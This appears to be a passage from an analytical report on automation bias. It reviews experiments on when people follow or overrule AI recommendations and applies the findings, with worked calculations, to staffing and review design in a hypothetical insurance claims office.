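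The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so there is no reason to think that a recorded answer works better than a 30-second wait. Across all the meals, cognitive forcing left accuracy almost unchanged, at 57% against 56%. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, participants must have done roughly five percentage points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled the gain they made when it was wrong.

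Experts can be even more reluctant to revise an answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw an AI tool's flags together with the image. The other eight recorded their findings first, then saw the flags and could revise. They changed 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI.

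Overall accuracy was 91% with immediate flags, 90% with late flags, and 94% for the AI alone. The trade-off is clearer in findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the answer key is most reliable. When the AI was right about these, radiologists with immediate flags were right 96% of the time and those with late flags 94%. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%.

Taken at face value, late flags therefore raised accuracy by four points on claims the AI got wrong and lowered it by two points on the rest. They would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. If the AI was wrong on 6% of claims, a missed error would have to be about eight times as bad as a false override before the delay did more good than harm. These thresholds are only a guide, because the differences are small for a study of 19 people, but a staged reveal is harder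 to justify when the aid is accurate.

The order made little difference for life-threatening findings. Radiologists confirmed 67% of the AI's flags for these findings when they saw the flags immediately and 65% when they saw them late. For other findings, they confirmed 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. If so, a staged reveal helps most with the cases people would otherwise skim.

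In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians used an AI system as either a first or a second opinion on diagnostic cases. Average scores were 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with conventional resources only. The three-point gap between AI first and AI second could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6. But clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

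The AI in that trial scored 87% by itself, so clinicians gained by letting it influence them. The trial is a reason to show the recommendation early if an office has a very good aid and wants the best decisions overall. However, average scores don't measure how many of the AI's mistakes clinicians caught under each order of presentation.

### Whether a staged reveal survives a deadline

Swaroop and colleagues tested the same two orders with and without time pressure. Participants played doctors choosing the best medicine for sick aliens, based on each alien's symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants scored one point for the best medicine and half a point for an acceptable one.

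One group saw the AI's recommendation, with a short explanation, alongside the puzzle. A second group saw it after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A third group got a random mixture of puzzles in these two formats and puzzles without the AI, and a fourth group never had the AI.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers on the screen in alternate blocks. After working with a timer, people kept up much the same pace without one. This made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare, but it is useful for managers to know, because reviewers who have learned to hurry may keep hurrying for a while after their caseload falls.

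In the second experiment, 316 new participants worked for a single 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or with none. The recommended time was 60 seconds per puzzle, plus 20 to reconsider a first answer, but people could run over. "Flawed" in the table covers both wrong and inferior recommendations.

| When the recommendation appeared | Timers | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed recommendations followed |
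|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| After a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, the differences between showing the recommendation immediately and revealing it in stages weren't statistically significant. With timers, people who saw it immediately followed more of the flawed recommendations, though average scores stayed close. The staged reveal still helped people avoid flawed recommendations under a deadline, arguably more than without one, but each puzzle took about a third longer.

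If there are always more cases waiting, that extra time cancels most of the benefit. With the staged reveal, people reject a larger share of the flawed advice they see, but hardly more of it per hour. At the speeds in the table, someone working against the timers for an hour with immediate recommendations would get through about 88 puzzles, including 35 with flawed advice, and would reject that advice 14 times. Someone who had to answer first would get through about 65, including 26 with flawed advice, and would reject it 15 times.

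Participants also differed consistently in how often they followed flawed advice, and their behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their behaviour in the second. Swaroop and colleagues used this measure to split them into two equal groups, over-reliers and the rest. The less reliant group did better with the AI than either people without it or the AI alone, but the over-reliers did not. Some of this difference follows from how the groups were defined, because following flawed advice lowers the score. But the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their behaviour in the first half and compared their scores in the second.

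A staged reveal, in which people answer before seeing the recommendation, helped over-reliers most. In the group that got a mixture of orders under time pressure, answering first raised over-reliers' accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. On easy puzzles it only slowed them down. Other participants were about as accurate on hard puzzles either way, and faster when they saw the recommendation immediately. This was an exploratory analysis of part of the data, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis than as a rule for assigning staff.

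The researchers also could not identify in advance who would rely too heavily on the recommendations. Questionnaire scores for personality and enjoyment of hard thinking correlated only weakly with over-reliance, and none of the correlations were statistically significant. The claims office would struggle too, because its seeded-error test gives each reviewer only about 17 errors. It could more easily assign the staged reveal by type of claim than by reviewer.

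However, switching between orders can make people more likely to follow flawed advice. Without timers, when flawed advice appeared immediately, participants in the mixed group followed it more often than people who always saw advice immediately. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, and it disappeared under time pressure. An office that uses a staged reveal only for difficult claims should therefore check that its reviewers don't become more trusting of the advice on other claims.

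The participants were members of the public solving self-contained puzzles, and the AI's explanations were easy to verify. Experts with a real deadline might behave differently. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 doctors and other clinicians who treat injured children in emergencies, where the evidence arrives in stages anyway. Participants listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds on each simulated patient and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

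For some patients, a screen summarised the findings as the report went on. For others, it also showed recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as without any AI. They were 1.26 times as high with the summary alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither kind of support slowed people down.

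The details of the experiment make it doubtful that the late recommendation made the difference. The direct comparison between the two kinds of support wasn't statistically significant. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which a recommendation was due, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. Those who saw it seldom changed their minds. They switched in 15 of the 66 decisions where a right recommendation contradicted an earlier wrong answer, and in two of the 31 where a wrong recommendation contradicted an earlier right one. Accuracy also didn't differ detectably between decisions with right and wrong recommendations, which is hard to explain if people were relying on them.

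A recommendation that arrives late in a rushed decision may do little harm mainly because it has little influence. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that an earlier recommendation would have more influence but would rest on less information. A claims office doesn't face that trade-off, because its files are complete when the review begins.

### Withholding some recommendations

An office could also show most recommendations but hide those most likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with AI support, and the AI was inaccurate on half of those six. One group saw every prediction and the other saw only a selection. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives,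 in which a condition is present but missed.

A blank space on the screen may influence people. If a clinician thinks it means the AI found nothing, they may stop looking. The claims office could reduce this risk by saying why the recommendation is missing ("the aid's confidence is low, so please judge this claim yourself"), though it should test the wording with seeded errors of both kinds.

### What two more minutes cost

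Suppose that recording a first answer and reconsidering it adds two minutes to a careful review in the claims office. A review then takes 14 minutes instead of 12, and the 2,160 minutes available each day cover 154 claims instead of 180. If errors are equally common in the claims that drop out, the catch rate has to rise from 80% to

$$0.80 \times \frac{14}{12} \approx 93\%$$

just to catch as many errors as before. Reviewers who now miss 20% of the errors would have to miss only 7%.

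The experiments suggest a smaller improvement than that. Cognitive forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48% in the meals experiment, and answering first under time pressure cut it from 59% to 44% in the alien puzzles, a reduction of about a quarter in each case. If a staged reveal cut the claims office's misses by the same proportion, the office's catch rate would rise to 85%.

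A good selection rule considerably lowers the catch rate needed to break even. In the earlier example, the 150 most doubtful claims held 24 errors and the next 30 held only 1.2. Dropping 26 of those 30 loses about one error, so the break-even catch rate is 83%, and 85% would be just above it. But the office could also leave the screen as it is and spend the two minutes on more reading, which in the head-start model would likewise raise the catch rate from 80% to 85%.

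The delay may be shorter than two minutes. Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to take longer when they had to answer first, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image. Individual times ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a study of 19 people could easily have missed a difference of a minute. The delay also depends on how reviewers worked before. If they used to accept claims unread, having to answer first will slow them down a lot, because they now have to open the file.

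People tend to stick to their first answers, so a hurried first answer can also keep a reviewer from accepting a correct recommendation. An office that wants a staged reveal should give reviewers enough time to form their first answer, even if it has to use the procedure on fewer claims.

Reviewers may also dislike answering first. The radiologists who did so rated the AI as less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. In the meals experiment, people found the cognitive forcing designs more complex than immediate advice. But such ratings aren't a reliable measure of how well a design works. Buçinca and colleagues found that the more participants trusted and liked the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong.

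On this evidence, a staged reveal is a poor default for all 600 claims. It makes most sense for inexperienced reviewers and for proposed refusals that would do serious harm if wrong, where the office cares much more about catching the aid's errors than about avoiding a few extra false overrides.

### Replacing advice with independent judgements

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that the reviewer should never see the recommendation. In their procedure, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI system judge the case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

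The researchers compared the tree with ordinary AI advice, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In three of the datasets (rearrests, fake videos and one of the skin cancer tasks), the people with AI advice had given their own answer immediately before seeing it, so the tree also outperformed a form of staged reveal.

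The tree was worse than people with advice at catching the AI's errors. It was about 12 points less accurate than they were when the AI was wrong, and about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

The reason is how each arrangement settles disagreements. When correct advice contradicted their own judgement, people adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person in the tree sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. But people rejected wrong advice that contradicted them 80% of the time, while the second person went against a wrong AI only 47% of the time.

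The procedure amounts to a majority vote of three. To overturn a wrong recommendation, both people have to get the case right. If each is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are unrelated to each other's and to the aid's, then

$$\text{catch rate} = p^2 \qquad \text{false override rate} = (1-p)^2$$

Let $a$ be the aid's accuracy. The vote beats the aid alone only if

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

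With an aid that is right on 94% of claims, $p$ has to exceed about 80%. In the claims office, 2,160 minutes would allow about 2.9 minutes for each first judgement and each tiebreak. In the head-start model, a reviewer who doesn't see the recommendation is right 79% of the time after 2.9 minutes. The office would then catch about 23 of the day's 36 errors, twice as many as now, but it would also overturn about 24 correct recommendations. It would make slightly more wrong decisions than the aid makes by itself, but they would do less harm in total if a missed error is five times as bad as a false override.

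That calculation holds only if people and the aid make unrelated mistakes, and the datasets suggest they don't. The disagreement rates that Berger and colleagues report imply that people judging alone were right in roughly 73% of cases when the AI was right and 57% when it was wrong. Some cases are hard for everyone. Multiplying 57% by the tiebreaker's 47% gives a catch rate of about 27%, no better than the 30% assumed for a brief review in the claims office.

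The tree also helps most where people reject a lot of good advice. The office's reviewers overrule only about 13 of 564 correct recommendations a day, so they rarely have this problem. The result might be quite different in a workplace where staff distrust the aid and ignore it.

Berger and colleagues have not yet shown that the tree performs as well when people actually follow it, because they built the pairs afterwards from people who had each judged the cases alone. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the aid had disagreed, and might read the file more carefully or try to guess which answer was the colleague's. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset, so an office with no spare staff would have to spend less time on the first judgements to make time for the tiebreaks.

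A reviewer can also influence the aid's judgement if the aid is a chatbot that accepts comments. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians can paste their own assessment into an AI system before it analyses the case, and according to the title, their input can steer it towards both accurate and harmful advice. To get two independent judgements, an office would have to save the aid's answer before the reviewer typed anything into it.

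## Keeping reviewers willing to overrule the recommendation

A reviewer can read the whole file, notice that the recommendation looks wrong and accept it anyway. More time and a better screen do little to help this reviewer. They may doubt their own reading or have learned that disagreeing causes trouble, and an organisation can address both problems.

### Following an aid that is plainly wrong

Most experiments on over-reliance use difficult tasks, so people who follow wrong advice may not know the answer. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, ruled out that explanation by using image classification tasks that workers could do perfectly without help. In four studies, 1,445 crowd workers (people who do small paid jobs online) did these tasks with recommendations from an AI, and a substantial share of them followed wrong recommendations.

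*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), an earlier conference version with three studies and 1,085 workers, reports that workers followed wrong recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. By comparison, Asch's students gave in to a single human opponent 3.6% of the time. The comparison is rough, because crowd workers often earn more by finishing quickly, and some may have copied the AI's answer without looking at the image. But workers were less likely to follow identical recommendations that came from humans, and haste alone would probably have affected both kinds about equally. The project's first results, in *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2020), also suggested that advice from an algorithm was persuasive even compared with advice presented as coming from a crowd.

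Liel and Zalmanson attribute part of this to normative pressure. They measured how uncomfortable workers felt about disagreeing with the AI, and this discomfort statistically accounted for some of the over-reliance. That conflicts with Deutsch and Gerard's view that a measuring instrument can sway people only by seeming to be right. In Liel and Zalmanson's account, the pressure comes from the legitimacy that workplaces and other social structures give to algorithms, so workers can feel it without worrying about offending the software. Crowd workers, for example, need good ratings from the clients who post jobs, and Tsuchiya and Baba admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%. These workers might guess that a client who supplies AI answers wants them to agree.

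It is hard to tell how much of the effect is normative, because people who followed the AI for some other reason might also have said that disagreeing felt uncomfortable.

Some of the influence is surely informational, meaning that reviewers treat the recommendation as evidence of the right answer. Psychonomic Society's *People conform* discusses experiments in which people conformed with a computer when choosing the job candidate with the highest combined score. One proposed explanation is that people regard computers as experts in arithmetic, so they are tempted to trust a computer even when it gets a sum wrong. This fits a study reported by Hedrih (2023) in *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks*, in which participants conformed more to an AI when counting and more to a human when deciding what an image meant. In a claims office, reviewers might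 therefore defer to the aid more readily on sums and policy dates than on whether a claimant's story is believable.

*Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of perceptual judgements in which people's confidence was a better predictor than their accuracy of whether they would change their minds. Their confidence also fell when they believed their partner was a machine, although the supposed humans and machines performed identically. This is a reason not to tell reviewers to overrule only when they are certain. Under that instruction, hesitant reviewers would accept the recommendation even when they were right to doubt it.

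The office can use its seeded-error test to find out whether reviewers are accepting errors they could have caught. Suppose they miss 70 of 100 seeded errors and, according to the logs, had opened the page that contradicted the recommendation in 25 of those cases. The office can give these 25 files to other reviewers with the same time limit but no recommendation. If the second group gets nearly all of them right, the evidence was clear enough, and the recommendation probably caused the misses. The office can't tell from the logs whether the original reviewers were persuaded or merely reluctant to object, so someone other than their manager should ask them in confidence.

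### When several aids agree

An organisation may run a case through several AI systems and show the reviewer all their answers. Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people respond to such panels. In their main study, 260 of the 348 participants saw advice from one, three or five AIs on 50 cases. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read each AI's prediction and explanation in turn, and answered again. Every AI was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and participants' first answers were right on 64%.

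Participants' final answers were more accurate with three AIs than with one in the income and dating tasks (73.7% against 70.6% for income), and five brought no further benefit. Adding AIs didn't consistently make people rely on them more. Agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect. The table shows how often participants with three AIs switched to the AI majority's answer when their own first answer differed from it.

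| Task | All three AIs right | All three AIs wrong | Majority right, one dissents | Majority wrong, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

When all the AIs on a panel gave the same wrong answer, participants kept their own correct answer in only 21% to 42% of cases, depending on the task. When one AI dissented, they kept it in 60% to 75% of cases.

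A dissenting AI made participants less likely to switch to the panel's answer in every case, whether the panel was right or wrong. This protected them from some bad advice but also made them reject more good advice, and it did little to help them tell the two apart. Participants switched to wrong panels about as often as to right ones, and in two of the tasks they switched to a unanimous panel slightly more often when it was wrong.

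The evidence for adding a dissenter is weaker for larger panels. When one AI out of five disagreed, participants switched their answers less in the reoffending and dating tasks, but they didn't keep significantly more of their correct answers in any task. When the five AIs split three to two, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

Tsuchiya and Baba also didn't control which cases got a unanimous panel, because they drew the AIs at random from a pool of 30 to 36 models for each task. The models presumably agree most on profiles that point strongly in one direction, so people may have switched more often on those cases partly because of the profiles themselves. Isolating the effect of dissent would require showing the same case to some people with a unanimous panel and to others with a dissenter.

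The dissenting AI also gave reasons for its answer, in addition to breaking the unanimity. There were only two possible answers, so those reasons always supported a participant who disagreed with the majority. Asch's subjects resisted the majority much better with a truthful partner, who gave no reasons for his answers.

Some of the switching was reasonable, because agreement is evidence. Suppose three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. The odds that a unanimous panel is right, against a person who is right 64% of the time and disagrees with it, are

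$$\frac{(0.7/0.3)^3}{0.64/0.36} \approx 7.1$$

or about 88%. Anyone who knew these figures should switch. If one AI dissents, it cancels out one of the other two, and the odds fall to $(0.7/0.3)/(0.64/0.36) \approx 1.3$, or about 57%. It then hardly matters which answer the person gives.

Three copies of the same model would also give odds of only 1.3, because the second and third copies add no information. The models in the experiment were in between, since they had learned from the same 500 cases. In the income task, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel switched to its answer 84% of the time and ended up right only 57% of the time, so the panel can't have been right in 88% of these disagreements.

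Participants' accounts suggest mixed motives. One said that when the AI "repeatedly presented views different from mine", the majority seemed more correct. Another said that repeated similar opinions "felt pressuring", and some described simply counting votes. Average ratings of felt pressure were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a 0 to 6 scale. They correlated with switching in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, which could be chance. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that people were partly conforming and partly using the majority as a statistical signal. That seems right, although the evidence for felt pressure is weaker.

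An office that runs a claim through the same model three times should not present the result as three opinions. If the answers come from systems that really differ, the screen can show the minority's answer and its reason, as Tsuchiya and Baba recommend. The office should then test the display with both right and wrong recommendations, to check whether reviewers have started to doubt everything.

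### Making it as easy to overrule as to accept

Reviewers who expect trouble for disagreeing with an aid may be right. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports on a controlled experiment from the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, in which managers wanted decision-makers to follow AI advice even when it was sub-par. If a reviewer's manager wants the same, a written right to overrule won't change much.

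Paperwork can discourage overrides even when managers don't. Suppose the claims office lets reviewers accept with one click but makes them fill in a form to overrule. Count a wrong decision of either kind as costing the reviewer one unit, and let $k$ be the burden of the form on the same scale. If $p$ is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, overruling is worth the trouble only if

$$p > (1-p) + k$$

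Without the form, the reviewer overrules when $p$ exceeds 50%. If the form is half as bad as a wrong decision ($k = 0.5$), the reviewer waits until $p$ exceeds 75%, which means odds of three to one. In the head-start model, that adds $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ to the 2.75 units of evidence needed to overrule. The results for a day of 3.6-minute reviews are:

| | No extra form | Form for overrides only |
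|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 27% | 11% |
| Errors caught | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| False overrides | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Share of overrides that are correct | 69% | 85% |

The form makes the override records look better while the review gets worse. A manager who examined only the overrides would see that 85% were justified and might credit the form with making reviewers more careful. Those records don't include the wrong recommendations that reviewers would have overruled without the form but accepted instead.

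The size of this effect depends on the invented value of $k$, and the conformity experiments didn't vary the paperwork. But in the model, a form lowers the catch rate most when reviews are short. With 12 minutes per claim, the same burden lowers it only from 80% to 69%, because reviewers more often find enough evidence to clear the higher threshold.

A claimant may need an explanation for an override, and the office can learn from it where the aid goes wrong. An acceptance also decides someone's claim, so the office can ask the same short question in both cases, such as which page of the file settles the matter. If the answer takes 15 seconds, 600 claims a day take 150 minutes, about 7% of the available time. Reviewers may start entering "page 1" for everything, but a spot check can detect that.

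Overruling would take reviewers less time if they only had to click once and give a page number, and someone else wrote the full explanation. The experienced assessor who audits the office's 24 daily overrides could write it, since they already have to read those files. The assessor should not send routine overrides back to the reviewer for more justification, because that would recreate the burden of the form.

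### Quotas and slow reviewers

A limit on overrides caps how many errors a reviewer can catch. Each reviewer in the claims office sees six wrong recommendations on an average day, so a limit of three overrides a day would hold the catch rate to about 50% even if the reviewer spotted every error. A minimum doesn't work either. If each reviewer had to overrule six recommendations a day but found only two errors, they would have to overrule four more, and the team could overturn up to 24 correct recommendations.

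Managers can create an unannounced quota by publishing each reviewer's override rate next to the team average, because people with high rates will probably try to lower them. Much of the difference between reviewers is luck. If a reviewer checks 100 claims a day and the aid is wrong on 6% of claims, the reviewer will see between two and ten wrong recommendations on about 19 days in 20. Someone with eight overrides in a day may just have had a bad batch. The office can watch the team's rate for sudden changes, which may mean that the aid has changed, without setting individual targets.

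Speed targets also limit overrides, because building a case against a recommendation usually takes longer than accepting it. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on one doubtful file uses the time for more than four other claims. If colleagues have to take on those claims, the reviewer's caution adds to their work. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students yielded more when their group could win a prize, even though the prize was for accuracy. A team bonus for clearing the queue would also give reviewers a direct reason not to stop over a doubtful file.

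The office could set aside time for doubtful claims. If it reserves a tenth of its 2,160 minutes, reviewers can spend 20 minutes on each of about 13 claims a day without asking permission or falling behind. That leaves about 3.2 minutes for an ordinary review. In the head-start model, this lowers the catch rate from 27% to 23%, so reviewers miss one or two more errors a day. To make up for this, the longer reviews would have to catch at least two errors that brief reviews would have missed. That seems achievable if reviewers have some skill at recognising doubtful claims, and the office can check by comparing the results with those of an ordinary month.

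Reviewers also have to believe they may use the time they have. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave participants a bonus for each correct answer, sometimes only if they finished within 30 seconds. People took an average of 20 seconds with the visible timer and about 30 when untimed, so they could have worked at their usual pace and still mostly met the limit. One participant admitted to simply going along with the AI in the timed cases. A target that managers consider generous can therefore make people hurry more than it requires.

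### Whether higher stakes make people more careful

In Liel and Zalmanson's experiments, workers conformed less to wrong recommendations when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact. Two experiments that raised the stakes with money had less encouraging results.

Haduong and Smith asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people get right only about 55% of the time without help. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. They normally earned a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer. In the high-pressure condition, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. Some participants saw only the verdict, some also saw the words that had influenced it, and others got a written explanation from ChatGPT.

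The first version of the paper reported that higher stakes helped people use the advice well, but the results in the later version are mixed. The threat of losing money made participants spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was wrong, they kept fewer of their correct answers if they saw no explanation (a drop of about 6%) or a written one (about 8%). When the explanation was highlighted words, they kept about as many as they did without the threat, and they accepted more of the AI's corrections.

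Participants had little chance to benefit from the extra effort. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. In the high-pressure condition, someone who always followed the AI would have lost an average of 15 cents per review, and someone who was right 55% of the time would still have lost 8.5 cents. Each person also saw only four wrong verdicts under each kind of pressure, so small differences between conditions are not very reliable.

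Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found signs that higher stakes can make people defer more. In this experiment, 52 participants looked at simulated X-rays of imaginary creatures made of blocks and decided whether each one had a bone disease. They judged 40 images alone and then judged them again with an AI that was right on 28. For one group the disease was mild, and they would lose part of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. For the other it was life-threatening, and they would lose part of a £4.50 bonus below 90% and all of it below 75%. (Everyone in fact received £4.50.)

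With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each image but was no more accurate. Its members gave significantly more wrong answers on the images the AI got wrong. When participants first answered correctly and then received wrong advice, the typical participant kept the correct answer 33% of the time with high stakes and 42% with low stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

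The money can't easily explain this. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 70%, earning roughly £1 of the £1.50 in the low-stakes group but nothing in the high-stakes group. The AI had been right just as often in the practice round, so participants had some chance to notice how unreliable it was. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have doubted their own judgement of these complicated images, or felt less responsible if they followed the AI.

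In the fitted statistical model, each standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds that people would keep a correct answer when stakes were low, but made almost no difference when stakes were high. This supports a milder claim than the paper's abstract, which describes participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took. Both groups rated the task as equally important, so the larger bonus and the deadlier disease may not have changed how much people cared.

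These results may conflict less than they seem to. Liel and Zalmanson's workers could classify every image correctly, so anyone who made an effort would see that the AI was wrong. Johnson's participants, like Haduong and Smith's, faced cases where a second look might only produce more doubt. Extra motivation may therefore help when checking reveals the error, and do little or even backfire when it doesn't. None of the three projects raised the stakes in the same way for easy and hard cases, so they can't confirm this explanation.

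The kind of stakes may also matter. Liel and Zalmanson's finding concerned a decision's effect on the world, while Haduong and Smith varied what participants themselves could lose, and Johnson changed both at once. On this evidence, the claims office has more reason to show reviewers what a wrong refusal does to a claimant than to fine them for missing one. Sympathy for claimants could make reviewers too ready to pay, so the office should check for this by seeding wrong payments as well as wrong refusals.

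### What reviewers should answer for

Reviewers will take most care over whatever their managers hold them accountable for. Rewarding them for the share of claims they decide correctly would discourage them from checking the recommendations, because wrongly overriding a few is enough to put a reviewer behind a colleague who accepts them all without checking.

Reviewers who are held responsible only for missed errors can protect themselves by overruling anything doubtful. Claimants then wait longer, and colleagues have to sort out the false overrides. If the office also punishes false overrides, reviewers may decide that the system's recommendation is the easiest answer to defend. "The system recommended it" sounds like an excuse a manager would accept, whereas a reviewer who wrongly overrules the system has nobody else to blame.

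Holding reviewers accountable for their process avoids some of these incentives. Reviewers have to show that they compared the recommendation with the file, whatever the outcome. For the earlier burst-pipe claim, the reviewer would check whether the policy had really lapsed and note the page with the renewal.

 

The signed answers in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment give this some indirect support, since students yielded least when they had to stand by their own judgement, although no manager was assessing their reasons.

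Process accountability can fail because people can learn to produce evidence of a check without doing it. To guard against this, the office could have an assessor re-examine two claims per reviewer each day, chosen at random regardless of whether the reviewer accepted the recommendation, and check whether the page the reviewer cited settles the claim. At 12 minutes each, the 12 claims would take the assessor 144 minutes a day. The assessor should judge them without knowing whether the reviewer agreed with the aid. Otherwise, overrides may get a closer reading, and reviewers will again find it safer to accept the recommendation.

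## Adding a second reviewer

When one reviewer misses too many errors, a colleague can check the same claim. This helps only if the colleague catches errors the first reviewer missed, so the benefit depends on how often both miss the same ones.

### How much a second check can add

Suppose either reviewer can stop a wrong recommendation, so it goes through only if both miss the error. Let $m$ be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and let $r$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same errors.

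Score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The probability that both miss is the average product of the two scores, which equals the product of their averages ($m^2$) plus their covariance. Each score has a variance of $m(1-m)$, so the covariance is $r$ times that amount:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

If two reviewers each miss a share $m$ of all errors, and the correlation between their misses is $r$, the second reviewer will miss a share $m + r(1-m)$ of the errors the first one missed. For example, if each misses 20% of all errors and $r$ is 0.5, the second will miss 60% of the errors that got past the first.

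With the catch rates assumed for the claims office, the formula gives:

| Arrangement | Total minutes per claim | Catch rate if misses are independent | Catch rate if $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 12 minutes | 12 | 80% | 80% |
| Two reviewers, 6 minutes each | 12 | 75% | 62.5% |
| Two reviewers, 12 minutes each | 24 | 96% | 88% |

With the same staff, one reviewer with 12 minutes catches more errors than two with six minutes each, even if the two reviewers' misses are independent. This depends on how much reviewers gain from the second six minutes. If one reviewer could catch more than about 55% of errors in six minutes, an independent pair would catch more than a single reviewer with 12.

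Doubling the staff raises the catch rate to 96% or 88%, but the office could instead use the extra people to review more claims. In the earlier example, the 180 most doubtful claims contained 25.2 of the day's 36 errors. A second 12-minute review of those claims would catch about four more errors if the reviewers' misses were independent, and about two if $r$ were 0.5. A first review of another 180 claims would catch about 3.7 if the remaining errors were spread evenly. A second review would therefore catch more errors only if $r$ were below about 0.08.

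A single reviewer with 24 minutes would also catch about 96% in the head-start model. But the model leaves out mistakes that more time doesn't fix. Second reviewers are most useful when they know something the first one doesn't. For example, a reviewer who misunderstands a foreign policy document may be just as confident in that reading after 24 minutes, while a colleague who knows that type of policy could spot the error in five.

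The office also has to decide whether one reviewer can overrule a recommendation or both must agree. If both had to agree, an independent pair with 12 minutes each would catch only 64% of errors, fewer than one reviewer alone. Letting either reviewer overrule avoids this but adds mistaken reversals. Reviewers now reverse about 13 correct recommendations a day, and pairs could reverse up to 26 if each reviewer kept the same rate.

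### Why two people miss the same errors

Two reviewers' misses can be strongly correlated even if the reviewers never communicate. Suppose the reviewers work independently, and half of the wrong recommendations are easy to spot. Each reviewer misses 10% of the easy half and 90% of the hard half. Each then misses 50% overall, and both miss the same 41%, so $r$ is 0.64. The second reviewer mostly catches errors that the first has already caught.

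The recommendation can make this worse. If the aid's summary omits the renewal notice on page 14, it misdirects both reviewers in the same way.

Breast cancer screening provides the best-documented evidence about pairs of reviewers, because many European programmes have two specialists read every mammogram. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues studied 99,013 Dutch screening examinations in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018). Neither radiologist knew the other's opinion, and the programme recalled a woman for further tests if either thought it necessary.

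The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers another 82. A supervisor found six more by rechecking images that the mammographer, who takes the X-rays, had considered suspicious. Another 162 were interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect and which are diagnosed before the next round.

If all 866 cancers were visible on the mammograms, the first readers missed 250, and the second readers found only a third of those. Assuming second readers miss as many cancers overall as first readers do, $r$ is about 0.54. But some of the interval cancers may have been invisible at the time or may have grown later. If only half of the interval cancers were visible, $r$ falls to about 0.38, and if none were, it is close to zero. Both radiologists could also see the mammographer's opinion, which was a shared source of influence.

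To find the extra cancers, the second readers recalled 612 women whom the first readers would have sent home, and 530 of them didn't have cancer.

An office can measure the overlap between reviewers by sending the same seeded errors to two people. If each person misses 20 of 100 errors, and 12 of those misses are the same, $r$ is 0.5. That estimate is very imprecise, since the 95% interval for the share that both miss runs from 7% to 20%. For most purposes, the office only needs to know that the pair caught 88 of the 100.

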